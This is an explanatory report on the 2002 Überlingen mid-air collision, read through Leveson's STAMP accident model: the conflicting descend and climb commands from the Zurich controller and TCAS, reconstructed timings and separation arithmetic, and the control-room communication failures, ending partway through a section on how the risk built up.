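# The Überlingen mid-air collision in STAMP analyses: conflicting instructions from a controller and a collision-avoidance system

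## What happened over Überlingen, and how does STAMP explain accidents?

The Überlingen mid-air collision happened over southern Germany, near Lake Constance, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A DHL Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with only its two pilots aboard. Both were at 36,000 feet, on tracks that crossed almost at a right angle, and an air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone, was responsible for both. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system instructed the same crew to climb, while the Boeing's system instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,890 feet, according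 to the reconstruction in the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) led the inquiry. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives two immediate causes. The first is that air traffic control did not notice in time that the aircraft were about to come too close, and gave the instruction to descend too late to guarantee the required distance. The second is that the Tupolev's crew followed that instruction, and kept following it after their own collision-avoidance system had told them to climb. These causes don't explain how two defences against collision came to work against each other, but the systemic causes the bureau adds, among them incomplete and partly contradictory rules for collision-avoidance systems, begin to explain it.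 Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the accident model STAMP to answer this kind of question.

### The controller and TCAS

Controllers prevent collisions by maintaining separation, which means keeping any two aircraft at least a minimum distance apart, either horizontally or vertically. They follow the aircraft on radar and give instructions by radio. A ground system, the short-term conflict alert (STCA), warns the controller when two aircraft are about to lose separation, but the warning helps only if the controller notices it and acts. In Zurich that night, the visual alert was out of service because of maintenance.

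The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is meant to prevent a collision when the separation between aircraft has failed or is about to fail. The international name for this type of system is airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). TCAS works on board and needs no ground station. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radios that reply with information including altitude, and uses the replies to compute how many seconds remain until the aircraft are closest. It is not fully independent of ground systems, because controllers' displays use the same transponders, and a wrong altitude from one of them could mislead both the controller and TCAS.

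Pilots receive two kinds of alert. At cruising heights, a traffic advisory comes when the remaining time drops below 48 seconds. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the symbol for the other aircraft turns amber. The crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but should not manoeuvre yet, because the display is too imprecise to steer by and the move would not be coordinated with the other crew. If the aircraft keep converging, a resolution advisory (RA) follows at 35 seconds. An RA is always a vertical command to climb, descend, or hold a certain vertical speed. A voice speaks it and a cockpit display shows the range of vertical speeds that will avoid the other aircraft. According to the FAA, the designers of TCAS expected crews to respond to a climb or descend command immediately and without clearance from the controller, reaching 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. Crews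 were to tell the controller once they had time.

When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate their advisories so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". If one aircraft has only a basic transponder, only the other crew gets an advisory. TCAS can also strengthen an advisory that is not working, or issue a reversal, a later advisory in the opposite vertical direction. The units do not take a controller's instructions into account, and they cannot ensure that either crew complies. It is dangerous for only one crew to comply, because if one crew obeys "descend" while the other descends against a command to climb, the first crew's manoeuvre reduces the vertical distance it was meant to increase.

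### Accidents as a problem of control

It is hard to say what failed here. The lone controller and the missing alert are obvious weaknesses, but the FAA reports that investigators also concluded that both crews were following their own companies' procedures. One company trained its crews to give TCAS priority over the controller, and the other did the reverse.

Analysts have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events, each necessary for the next. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, and the weakened tank bursts under pressure. A better coating or a stronger tank would prevent the accident by breaking the chain. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, objects that analysts choose the events subjectively, apart from the few that directly produce the loss, and that a chain can barely represent feedback. It can also miss accidents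 in which nothing breaks. In one of her examples, the leg sensors on NASA's Mars Polar Lander gave false signals as the legs unfolded, and the landing software treated these as touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. Engineers knew that the sensors behaved this way, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements.

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Its basic unit is the safety constraint, a condition the system must meet to stay out of a hazardous state. An accident happens when the system as a whole does not enforce its constraints. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses examples from aviation, and two of its constraints closely fit the defences over Überlingen. Aircraft must satisfy minimum separation, and if they violate it, someone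 or something must detect the violation and prevent a collision. The second constraint deliberately does not mention a collision-avoidance system, because an analyst should not yet commit to a solution at that stage.

This definition is broad enough to cover every accident, including those that begin with a broken part, and Leveson considers this a strength. It also means that no accident could be evidence against STAMP, so the model has to be judged by what analysts find when they use it.

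Enforcing a constraint requires a control loop. A person, organisation or machine issues control actions and receives feedback on their effects. It chooses those actions using a process model, which is its representation of the state of the thing it controls. A thermostat's model may need only one or two variables, while the model for air traffic control is very large. A human who works with automation also needs a model of how the automation behaves. Problems arise when the process model no longer matches the actual state, for example when a crew believes that a climbing aircraft is descending.

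Poor feedback is one way this can happen. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Adding the missing movement to the software was a better remedy than fitting stronger pedals, which would have treated only the symptom.

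Real systems contain many such loops, and a control structure is a diagram that combines them. Controllers with more authority appear higher on the page, with control actions going down and feedback coming up. A downward arrow means only that a channel for commands exists. Analysts must still examine whether a command arrives, whether it is the right one and whether anyone obeys it.

In STAMP texts, "controller" means any controlling component, such as a regulator, a pilot or a piece of brake software. In aviation, it means the person at the radar screen. Leveson uses both senses within a single paragraph on TCAS. Confusing them here could seriously mislead readers. "Two controllers gave the Tupolev's crew conflicting instructions" is true in the STAMP sense, but it would wrongly suggest to most readers that two air traffic controllers were involved, when the second one on the Zurich night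 shift was resting. This report uses "controlling component" for the general sense and "controller" for the human air traffic controller.

### Unsafe control actions, and the two methods

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types and illustrate them with an aircraft's autobrake, which applies the wheel brakes automatically after landing.

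| How the control action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when the situation requires it | The autobrake is armed but does not brake after touchdown |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The autobrake brakes during a normal take-off |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The autobrake starts braking too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The autobrake releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

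Whether an action in these examples is unsafe depends on its context. Braking can be safe or unsafe depending on whether the aircraft is landing or taking off, so an entry that left this out would be useless to a designer. An action also still counts as unsafe when there is a safeguard elsewhere in the system. Pilots can brake by hand if the autobrake does nothing, but the autobrake's inaction is still unsafe because, in the worst case, manual braking will not work or will come too late. Likewise, an air traffic controller's late instruction is an unsafe control action however good the TCAS on board may be.

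Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete" but offer no proof with the claim. Leveson's 2004 list was also narrower, since its last type covered only actions that stop too soon, not those that go on too long. The list is still a useful checklist because it makes the analyst consider inaction and bad timing as well as plainly wrong commands.

STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, which analysts apply through two methods. One of them, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), is for accidents that have already happened. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list what a CAST analyst should establish about each component: its safety responsibilities, the unsafe control actions that occurred, the circumstances that explain them, and the flaws in its process model. Establishing the circumstances matters most for the people involved, because it requires working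 out why an action looked reasonable to them at the time.

Analysts use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards in advance, ideally before the system is built. They decide which losses and hazards to prevent, draw the control structure, check it for unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios in which each could occur. The scenarios also cover safe commands that are not carried out. Older texts use the names more loosely. Wong (2004), in *A STAMP model of the Überlingen aircraft collision accident*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, calls STAMP itself a method.

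The evidence that these methods outperform older ones comes largely from the people who developed them. Leveson and Thomas write that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that the traditional techniques found, and more. MIT's list of STAMP publications includes a later evaluation, from July 2024, which Thomas also co-wrote. Specialists from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the UN's civil aviation organisation and NASA tried STPA on real systems and identified both benefits and limitations.

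### One pilot, two sources of commands

For a single aircraft, the simplest control structure that includes TCAS has four boxes. The aircraft is at the bottom, and the pilot is above it, moving the flight controls and reading the instruments. The controller is above the pilot, gives instructions by radio, and gets feedback from radar and the pilot's reports. TCAS also gives the pilot advisories, by voice and on a display, using information from the aircraft's sensors and the transponders of other aircraft.

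It is not obvious where TCAS belongs in a STAMP control diagram. Leveson and Thomas draw aircraft automation below the flight crew because the crew commands it. But a resolution advisory goes from TCAS to the crew, and Leveson classes it as a control action in her analysis of TCAS. If height represents authority, anyone who draws TCAS above, below or level with the controller is taking a position on whose command should count for more, a question the diagram cannot settle.

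The controller and TCAS are two controlling components that address the same pilot, with no link between them. Leveson points out that the controller does not know which advisory TCAS has given. TCAS also receives no data on the controller's instruction, since the process model she describes for it contains data only on its own aircraft, other aircraft, and the cockpit displays and controls. Each can therefore give an instruction that is reasonable given its own information but contradicts the other's.

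Leveson calls this arrangement an overlap area, where two controlling components influence the same object and their commands may conflict. Leveson and Thomas note that parallel control can be an advantage where each side must act quickly or independently of the other, and a last defence against collision would be of little use if it had to wait for a controller on the ground. But any contradiction reaches the pilot unresolved, with about half a minute left to deal with it. Leveson wrote in 2004 that designers must resolve the conflict in some way. She suggested a precedence rule under which the pilot would always follow TCAS when instructions conflict. She added that such a rule adds another unsafe control action to the list, because a pilot might not follow it.

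## How did the controller and TCAS come to give opposite instructions?

The controller's instruction to descend and the TCAS command to climb were issued independently and reached the Tupolev's crew almost together. The controller started speaking at 21:34:49 UTC (23:34:49 local time) and finished just under eight seconds later, as TCAS issued its command.

The evidence for these seconds is unusually good. The BFU combined the flight data and voice recorders of both aircraft with radar, radio and TCAS data. The crash destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but each unit also stores data about the other aircraft, and the manufacturer helped investigators read the Tupolev's damaged memory chip bit by bit. The chip held the vertical speed and height of both aircraft and the distance between them, recorded about every two seconds, though it stored heights only in steps of 128 feet.

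It is unclear whether the Tupolev's crew began to descend just before the TCAS command or as it sounded, because the BFU's report gives two times for the start of the descent. In the main text, the pilot pushes the control column forward at 21:34:56, while a summary of cockpit events puts the start of the descent two seconds earlier. *Final Report*, a review that compiled a more detailed timeline of the accident, also found minor ambiguities and inconsistencies in the English version of the BFU's report.

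### The last minute

The times below come from the BFU, and the distances come from the Tupolev's TCAS memory. Values marked "about" are estimated from the readings just before and after.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds to collision | Distance apart (nautical miles) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | 9.94 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | about 8.5 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
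| 21:34:56 | 36 | 7.11 | TCAS commands the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | about 5.7 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | 4.30 | The Boeing's crew receives "increase descent" |
| 21:35:13 | 19 | about 3.7 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew about traffic to their right, but the Boeing is to their left |
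| 21:35:19 | 13 | about 2.5 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | 1.54 | The Tupolev's crew receives "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Five men were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander flew the aircraft from the left seat. An instructor in the right seat supervised him and handled the radio, and the BFU regards the instructor as the pilot in command. A navigator, a flight engineer and a copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them. More than two minutes before the collision, the crew began discussing the Boeing, which their TCAS display showed approaching from the left. At 21:34:36 the commander said he had it in sight, and then that the display showed a height difference of zero.

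The instructor told the commander to descend before the controller had finished his transmission. Then TCAS commanded a climb. The copilot pointed this out, and the instructor replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot asked whether they should descend.

Six seconds after the TCAS command, the commander pulled the control column back, and the descent stopped getting steeper. This was the closest the crew came to following the advisory. The BFU says he could have been responding late to TCAS or to the copilot's remark, but it believes he was moderating a descent he had begun too abruptly. The engine data support this view, because thrust did not increase, as it normally would for a climb. A second later, the controller repeated his instruction and the discussion stopped. The commander pushed the column forward again, and the rate of descent rose to more than 2,000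 feet per minute. The crew's choice was largely a result of the rules and training they had been given.

The controller next told the crew that the Boeing was at two o'clock, to the right of the nose, but it was at ten o'clock. The instructor asked where it was, and the copilot answered that it was on the left. The navigator said it would pass beneath them. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS commanded a stronger climb, and only the copilot commented.

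In the Boeing, the copilot had handed over the controls and gone to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit 12 seconds before the traffic advisory, so the captain was alone when TCAS commanded a descent. He disconnected the autopilot within about two seconds and began to descend. The copilot was back in his seat by the time TCAS commanded them to increase the descent. The BFU concluded that the crew had responded correctly. Because others were using the radio channel, they could not report their manoeuvre until 23 seconds after the first command. The controller did not hear them because he had turned to a third aircraft on another frequency.

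The Boeing's crew could hear the controller's calls to the Tupolev, but the Tupolev's crew heard nothing from the Boeing until 13 seconds before the collision. Russia argued, in a statement attached to the German report, that the Boeing's crew therefore had a real possibility of avoiding the accident. That would have been difficult, because the controller's first call did not say where the Tupolev was and ended just as the Boeing's captain received his own TCAS command to descend. He would have had to work out that the call concerned the aircraft on his display and that its crew would disregard their TCAS, and then disregard his own.

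Neither crew could tell by sight whether the other aircraft was higher or lower, or how its height was changing, until it was too late to manoeuvre. The night was clear and the aircraft's lights were visible from a distance, but there was no moon and no view of the ground. The BFU calculated that, when the resolution advisories came, the Boeing's apparent size from the Tupolev was 2.3 milliradians, about that of a one-centimetre object just over four metres away.

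### Why TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb

TCAS estimates the time until closest approach by dividing the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed, which was about 718 knots according to the TCAS data. At that speed, the distance of 9.94 nautical miles at the traffic advisory works out to 50 seconds, and the 7.11 nautical miles at the resolution advisory to 36 seconds. These times are close to the thresholds of 48 and 35 seconds that apply at this height. TCAS also checks whether the aircraft will be too close vertically, which was clearly the case here because both were in level flight at nearly the same height.

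TCAS then had to select which aircraft should climb. Both aircraft carried TCAS II version 7, which is designed to avoid advisories that make aircraft cross each other's height, so the higher one should normally climb and the lower one descend. The Tupolev was only about 50 feet higher, and the BFU identifies this difference as the deciding factor.

A difference of 50 feet is small relative to the precision of the instruments. Each aircraft reported its height to TCAS in increments of 25 feet, and the two heights were one or two increments apart. The computers that supplied the heights were accurate to within 25 feet, so in the worst case their errors could account for the whole difference. Other measurements indicate that the Tupolev was probably higher. The Boeing's flight recorder gives an average of 36,005 feet before the encounter, and a ground station in Austria had measured the Tupolev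 at 36,040 feet 25 minutes earlier.

The controller's instruction played no part in TCAS's choice of advisory, and the Tupolev's movement did not yet reflect that instruction. TCAS recorded the Tupolev descending at 155 feet per minute when it issued the advisory. In the preceding 24 seconds, the recorded vertical speed had varied between a climb of 217 feet per minute and a descent of 166, which is normal for an aircraft holding its height. TCAS also calculates vertical speed from successive height reports, so its figures lag slightly behind the aircraft's actual vertical speed.

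The controller chose a direction on a different basis. The Tupolev's flight strip, the slip controllers use to track a flight, already showed a descent to 35,000 feet a little further along the route. Swiss rules assigned odd-numbered flight levels to that route, and 35,000 feet (flight level 350) counts as odd because it is 35 in thousands of feet. Telling the crew to descend to that height could resolve the conflict by bringing forward a change that was due anyway.

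The contradiction was therefore partly due to chance. The controller's instruction to descend matched a planned change of level, and the direction of the TCAS instruction depended on an altitude difference of a few tens of feet between the aircraft. If the Tupolev had been slightly lower than the Boeing, TCAS would probably have instructed the Tupolev's crew to descend as well.

### What each manoeuvre would have achieved

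We can estimate how far an aircraft would have moved if its crew had responded as the designers of TCAS assumed. The training requirements quoted by the BFU call for pilots to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and accelerate vertically at about a quarter of gravity. For an ordinary climb or descend command, the target vertical speed is 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second.

The following figures are arithmetic from those assumptions, not published simulation results:

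- The aircraft does not move vertically for the first five seconds.
- A quarter of gravity is about 8 feet per second squared, so reaching 25 feet per second takes 3.1 seconds. The aircraft moves 39 feet in that time (half of 25 × 3.1).
- Of the 36 seconds between the advisory and the collision, 27.9 remain. At 25 feet per second, the aircraft moves another 697 feet.
- The total is 736 feet, or about 740.

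The result does not depend much on how one reads the five-second rule. If the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds, as the FAA reads the rule, a steady build-up to that rate would add about 100 feet.

Combining this movement with the initial difference of 50 feet gives four cases.

| Case | Calculation (feet) | Vertical distance at closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow their resolution advisories | 736 + 736 + 50 | about 1,520 feet |
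| Only the Boeing manoeuvres, by descending | 736 + 50 | about 790 feet |
| Only the Tupolev manoeuvres, by descending | 736 − 50 | about 690 feet |
| Both descend in the same way | 736 − 736 + 50 | about 50 feet |

Either descent alone would have prevented the collision. The two together kept the aircraft at nearly the same height all the way down.

Published simulations cover only the case in which both crews follow TCAS. Specialists at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, simulated the encounter three times using different data sources. According to the BFU, they found that TCAS had issued its advisories as designed, and that these would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU does not give a simulated distance to compare with the 1,520 feet, or a simulated result for either aircraft descending alone.

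The recorded flight paths provide a check on those two cases. The Boeing responded more gently than the calculation assumes, taking 12 seconds after the autopilot was off to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. If that rate built up steadily and then stayed at 1,500, the Boeing would have lost about 700 feet by the time of the collision. If the Tupolev had stayed level, it would have passed about 750 feet above the Boeing.

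The check is simpler for the Tupolev because the height of the collision shows how far it descended. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,005 feet, the Tupolev would have been about 1,115 feet below it. This separation is larger than the one in the table because the Tupolev began descending earlier and descended faster than 1,500 feet per minute for much of the time.

The controller's instruction also assumed that the Boeing would stay level. If it had, his instruction would have prevented the collision. But he gave it too late to maintain the required separation, which in this airspace was 1,000 feet vertically if the aircraft were too close horizontally. The BFU calculated that, at a normal rate of descent, he needed to give it at least a minute earlier. TCAS is designed to provide a smaller vertical distance, about 600 feet at closest approach at this height, and either descent alone would have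 achieved that.

TCAS could also have reversed its commands with little loss of separation. If it had commanded the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to climb, the aircraft would have ended up about 1,420 feet apart (736 + 736 − 50), only 100 feet less than with the commands it actually gave. There is good reason to avoid crossing manoeuvres, because a crew that responds late may be at the other aircraft's height at the wrong moment, but in this encounter there would have been plenty of time to cross. A climb was therefore not the only safe manoeuvre for the Tupolev, and the TCAS units could have matched the controller's instruction if they had received it.

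Switzerland asked the German investigators, the BFU, to name as an immediate cause the Tupolev's descent through its assigned height of 35,000 feet at about 1,900 feet per minute. The commander had begun to pull back five seconds before the collision, at about 35,100 feet. The BFU agreed that this was too late and too slow to level off at 35,000 feet, but did not add it to the causes. A perfect level-off might have prevented contact, but it would have left the Tupolev only about 110 feet above the Boeing, so it was not an adequate defence against a collision.

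### Why TCAS did not reverse its commands

TCAS Version 7 could issue a reversal, which in this case would have instructed the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to climb. The Tupolev was already descending, so its crew could have followed both the controller and TCAS. Reversals are intended for encounters in which the aircraft have changed places vertically, which can easily happen when one crew manoeuvres against its advisory. The BFU lists four conditions that all had to be met for a reversal.

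| Condition for a reversal | In this encounter |
|---|---|
| The predicted vertical distance at closest approach is greater in the new direction than in the original one, and is more than 100 feet | The bureau gives no predicted value |
| The aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction | Not met |
| At least 9 seconds have passed since the first resolution advisory | Met from 21:35:05 |
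| At least 4 seconds remain before the calculated moment of collision | Met until about 21:35:28 |

The timing conditions thus left a calculated window of about 23 seconds for a reversal. The small difference in height prevented one. The Tupolev had to be more than 100 feet below the Boeing for the difference to count in the new direction.

The stored heights suggest that the aircraft changed vertical order but did not move far enough apart to avoid colliding. Between 21:35:04 and 21:35:23, the Tupolev was in either the same 128-foot height step as the Boeing or the one below. It had started descending sooner and more steeply. So during at least part of this time, TCAS was commanding the lower aircraft to climb and the higher one to descend, and they would have crossed heights if both had obeyed. At 21:35:24, according to the BFU, the aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, less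 than 100 feet apart.

The Boeing's compliance with TCAS helped keep that gap small. At 21:35:10, TCAS had strengthened its command to "increase descent" because the predicted distance between the aircraft was not increasing. This command calls for a descent rate of 2,500 feet per minute, and the Boeing reached about 2,600. The BFU notes that the height difference shrank as the crew complied.

By a rough calculation, had the Boeing kept descending at 1,500 feet per minute, it would have been at about 35,300 feet at 21:35:32, some 400 feet above the Tupolev. This assumes that the Tupolev would have flown as it did. The Boeing's captain had no way of knowing that a weaker response would be safer. The stronger descent would have helped if the Tupolev's crew had obeyed their own advisory to climb, but because the Tupolev was descending too, it brought the Boeing back towards the Tupolev.

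TCAS coordinates the direction of advisories between aircraft, but each unit strengthens its own advisory independently. The Tupolev's crew received "increase climb" 14 seconds after the Boeing's crew received "increase descent". The BFU attributes the different timing to the TCAS logic's use of extrapolated flight paths instead of tracked ones. The Tupolev's crew received the stronger command only eight seconds before the collision, when they were still descending and their vertical speed differed from the required climb rate by more than 4,000 feet per minute.

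The designers deliberately made reversals difficult to trigger because pilots would lose trust in a system that often changed its commands. But a threshold of 100 feet works poorly when both aircraft descend at similar rates, because they can remain close together for the whole encounter without meeting it. Eurocontrol also simulated the collision with CP 112, a modification to the logic that existed before the accident. In that simulation TCAS issued a reversal, and the Boeing's crew could have avoided the Tupolev by following it.

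## What does a STAMP analysis find in the Zurich control room?

The controller did not tell the Tupolev's crew to descend until 43 seconds before the collision, and he did not learn in time that the Boeing was descending too. In a thesis, Brian Wong looked for the reasons in the control room, using a STAMP model built around the controller and the Zurich centre. According to the abstract, Wong first examined the role and safety problems of each component, then how the components interacted and why communication between them failed. Wong also used a further model to trace how conditions in the control room had developed over time, and ended the thesis with recommendations.

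*Engineering a Safer World* adapts Wong's diagrams of the communication links and explains why most of the links failed. Neither the abstract nor the book follows the controller's beliefs from moment to moment, so the account below reconstructs them from the investigation's findings, in STAMP's terms.

### The people around the controller

Wong's first diagram shows the links that should have been available. It has about twenty boxes, with the controller on duty at the centre. The other boxes include the crews of the three aircraft he was handling and several people who were in the building that night or had recently left it.

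| Person or group | What they could contribute | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The second controller on the night shift | Staff the other workstation | Was in the break room |
| The controller's assistant | Comment and help in an emergency | Was reluctant to offer ideas |
| The supervisor and other staff from the earlier shift | Brief the night shift | Gave inadequate briefings |
| Staff working on the technical changes | Help in an emergency | Were in the room, but the controller did not realise he could call on them |

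The technical work reorganised the sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers divide among their workstations, and took equipment out of service.

*Engineering a Safer World* briefly explains why several of them acted as they did. The people giving the briefings lacked information themselves, and each thought that passing on certain facts was somebody else's job. The assistant felt that speaking up would overstep his role. Nobody had made clear who should tell the controller what. Better equipment would not have solved these problems, since the people concerned were within speaking distance of him or had been earlier in the evening.

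### One controller at two workstations

The Boeing and the Tupolev were on one radio frequency, 128.050 MHz. A delayed Airbus A320 approaching Friedrichshafen was on another, 119.920 MHz, which the controller used from a second workstation. According to the FAA, the second radar monitor was ten feet from the first, and the controller had to walk between them several times. The FAA blames this for a lapse in his attention to the two aircraft that collided.

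Only one party can transmit on a shared radio frequency at a time, so Wong's diagrams mark such links as partial even when a controller listens constantly. Staying in touch with all three aircraft would have taken two controllers at two consoles. With one controller, each link depended on which console he was at, so the Boeing's crew could report their descent on a working radio, on the correct frequency, without reaching him.

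The unexpected A320 was only one more aircraft, but it overloaded the controller because there was nobody to take the second workstation.

### What the controller believed

The conflict began to develop about nine minutes before the collision, when Zurich approved the Boeing crew's request to climb to 36,000 feet, the Tupolev's height, at 21:26:36. The Boeing reached that height at 21:29:50, but the BFU notes that its pilots did not report this. For the next five minutes, the radar data were enough to show that two aircraft at the same height were converging. This information was on one screen while the controller was often at the other, so missing feedback does not fully explain why he noticed the conflict so late.

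When the controller did notice the conflict, his process model was correct. Both aircraft were still level, so moving one would be enough to separate them. His model went out of date about nine seconds after he began to speak, when the Boeing started to descend on the command from TCAS.

The Tupolev's crew did not acknowledge the first instruction, so the controller repeated it at 21:35:03. The two instructions were unsafe for different reasons. The first came too late, because the aircraft reached the horizontal minimum of seven nautical miles just as he finished speaking, while both were still close to 36,000 feet. The second was unsafe because TCAS had by then commanded the Tupolev's crew to climb. The controller could not have known about that command. As far as he could tell, an urgent instruction had gone unanswered, so it was sensible to repeat it.

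This time the crew acknowledged, and the controller saw on radar that the Tupolev was descending. He took the conflict as solved and returned to the A320. *Engineering a Safer World* concludes from Wong's second diagram, which shows the actual links, that no complete feedback loop remained at the time of the accident. That may be right as a general description, but it obscures how the controller was misled. His loop with the Tupolev worked for those few seconds, and both the crew's reply and the radar supported his belief that the danger had passed. He lacked information about the Boeing, which he had less reason to check because he had not asked its crew to do anything.

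The controller's message placed the Boeing on the wrong side of the Tupolev, which suggests that his picture of the traffic was not entirely accurate. He may have misjudged the aircraft's relative positions or misspoken, and the recorded words don't show which.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist in Bielefeld, suspected soon after the accident that the controller's mistake led the Tupolev's crew to think there was a third aircraft that their TCAS was not displaying. He writes in RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* that the official investigation confirmed this. If so, the controller's message made the crew's process model less accurate while their own display was correct. But they had already been descending for about 15 seconds when the message came, so it cannot explain why they chose to descend.

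### When the news of the Boeing's descent reached him

Radio or radar could still have corrected the controller's belief. But he was occupied with the A320 when the Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio. Zurich's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and it first showed the Boeing's descent at 21:35:24.

That left the controller eight seconds. His first instruction to the Tupolev had taken almost that long to say, so even if he had been watching the screen, he would have had no time to explain a change of plan to either crew, and that crew would have had no time to carry it out. The next radar picture was due after the collision. At their closing speed, the aircraft came about 2.4 nautical miles closer between pictures.

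A controller can tolerate a 12-second delay when keeping aircraft many miles apart, because he acts minutes ahead, but the same delay is far too long in the last half-minute before a collision, when TCAS is also issuing commands. *Engineering a Safer World* treats such delays as a cause of accidents in their own right. Every control loop has them, and its designer must allow for them. The book also cites a basic principle of systems theory, that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." The controller's measuring channel was good enough for keeping aircraft separated, but not for supervising an avoidance manoeuvre that had already begun.

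The claim that the controller should have kept watching deserves caution, because doing so would have improved the odds of avoiding the collision only slightly. If he had stayed at the first workstation, he would probably have heard the Boeing's report at 21:35:19. He would then have had 13 seconds to understand that both aircraft were descending, decide which to move, and speak.

### Which lost warnings could have prevented the conflict

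A diagram of working and broken links shows how isolated the controller was, but it gives every link the same weight, even though their timing differed greatly. The BFU calculated that he needed to give his instruction at least a minute earlier to maintain separation, which means by about 21:33:49. Any warning after that could at best have helped him limit the danger.

| Source of information | What it would have told him | When | Why it did not help |
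|---|---|---|---|
| Visual STCA | The aircraft were about to lose separation | About 21:33:00 | Not available during the technical work |
| Telephone call from Karlsruhe | The same | Once a call got through | No working line |
| RA downlink | TCAS had issued commands to both crews | From 21:34:56 | Zurich had no such system |
| Acoustic STCA | The aircraft were about to lose separation | 21:35:00 | Nobody in the room heard it |
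| The Boeing crew's radio report | The Boeing was descending | 21:35:19 | He was dealing with the A320 |
| Radar picture | The Boeing was descending | 21:35:24 | Too late to act on |

The visual STCA was probably the most serious loss of equipment. It was unavailable because the radar system was running in a reduced fallback mode. With the alert working, the controller would have had about two and a half minutes' warning, some 45 seconds more than he needed to separate the aircraft in the ordinary way. If he had reacted within that margin, the Tupolev would have been at or near 35,000 feet before either TCAS unit had reason to issue a resolution advisory, and his instructions would not have conflicted with TCAS.

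Still, he was dividing his time between two monitors and might not have seen a visual alert immediately, so it would have given him at most two and a half minutes. An acoustic alert is better for a controller working alone because he can hear it while facing the other way. *Engineering a Safer World* describes the acoustic alert as "theoretically working", but it came two minutes later than the visual alert would have, after he had already given his first instruction.

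Hearing the acoustic alert might not have helped the controller. It sounded three seconds before he repeated his instruction, and it carried no information about TCAS or about which aircraft should move. The natural response would have been to repeat the instruction to descend, perhaps more urgently. A display of the resolution advisories could have shown him, before he spoke again, that TCAS was instructing the Tupolev to climb. To improve safety, added feedback has to include the variable missing from the controller's process model, which in those seconds was the TCAS command.

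Wong's second diagram also marks the link between the Tupolev's crew and their own TCAS as broken, because the crew ignored the advisory. "Broken" is questionable here, since the crew heard the command and the channel therefore worked. The problem was how the crew responded. Repairing the channel or adding a backup would not address that, but examining training, rules and competing commands could.

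The book adds that TCAS can only give the crew information, so it could not control the aircraft. This is hard to reconcile with the 2004 paper, in which Leveson classes a resolution advisory as a control action. The book's looser wording matters because a crew may reasonably weigh information against other information, whereas a command raises the question of whether they must obey it.

### The calls from Karlsruhe

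Controllers at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the conflict developing on their screens. Because both aircraft were under Zurich's control, the Karlsruhe controllers tried to telephone the controller there. None of their eleven calls got through.

Zurich should have had three ways of receiving such a call. The main telephone system was out of service for planned maintenance. A bypass system was supposed to take over, but the FAA reports that it was wrongly programmed. The controller did not know about the third, a mobile phone at the supervisor's desk. The same faults kept him from reaching Friedrichshafen, where the A320 was about to land.

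The failures of the three telephones were related, so together they gave less protection than three independent telephones would have. If each failed independently one time in a hundred, all three would fail together once in a million. Switching off the main system made the centre depend on the backup, which exposed an error that could otherwise have gone unnoticed. The third telephone was of no use to someone who had never heard of it. The eleven attempts were not independent either, since each met the same obstacle.

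*Engineering a Safer World* lists the failure of the bypass telephone system among the "unusual situations" of the night, together with the delayed A320. The A320 was late by chance, but the FAA attributes the bypass failure to wrong programming, which a test before the maintenance could have revealed.

The book also describes a weakness at the borders between organisations. Jacques Leplat, a French researcher whose work Leveson draws on, found that accidents are especially likely where the areas of two controlling components meet, as those of Zurich and Karlsruhe did. Karlsruhe had better information about the conflict, but Zurich controlled the aircraft, so the arrangement was safe only as long as the centres could talk to each other.

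### How the risk built up

Only one controller was in the room because, when traffic was light at night, one controller worked while the other rested. The BFU found that management and quality assurance had tolerated this practice for years, although according to *Engineering a Safer World* it was not officially allowed.

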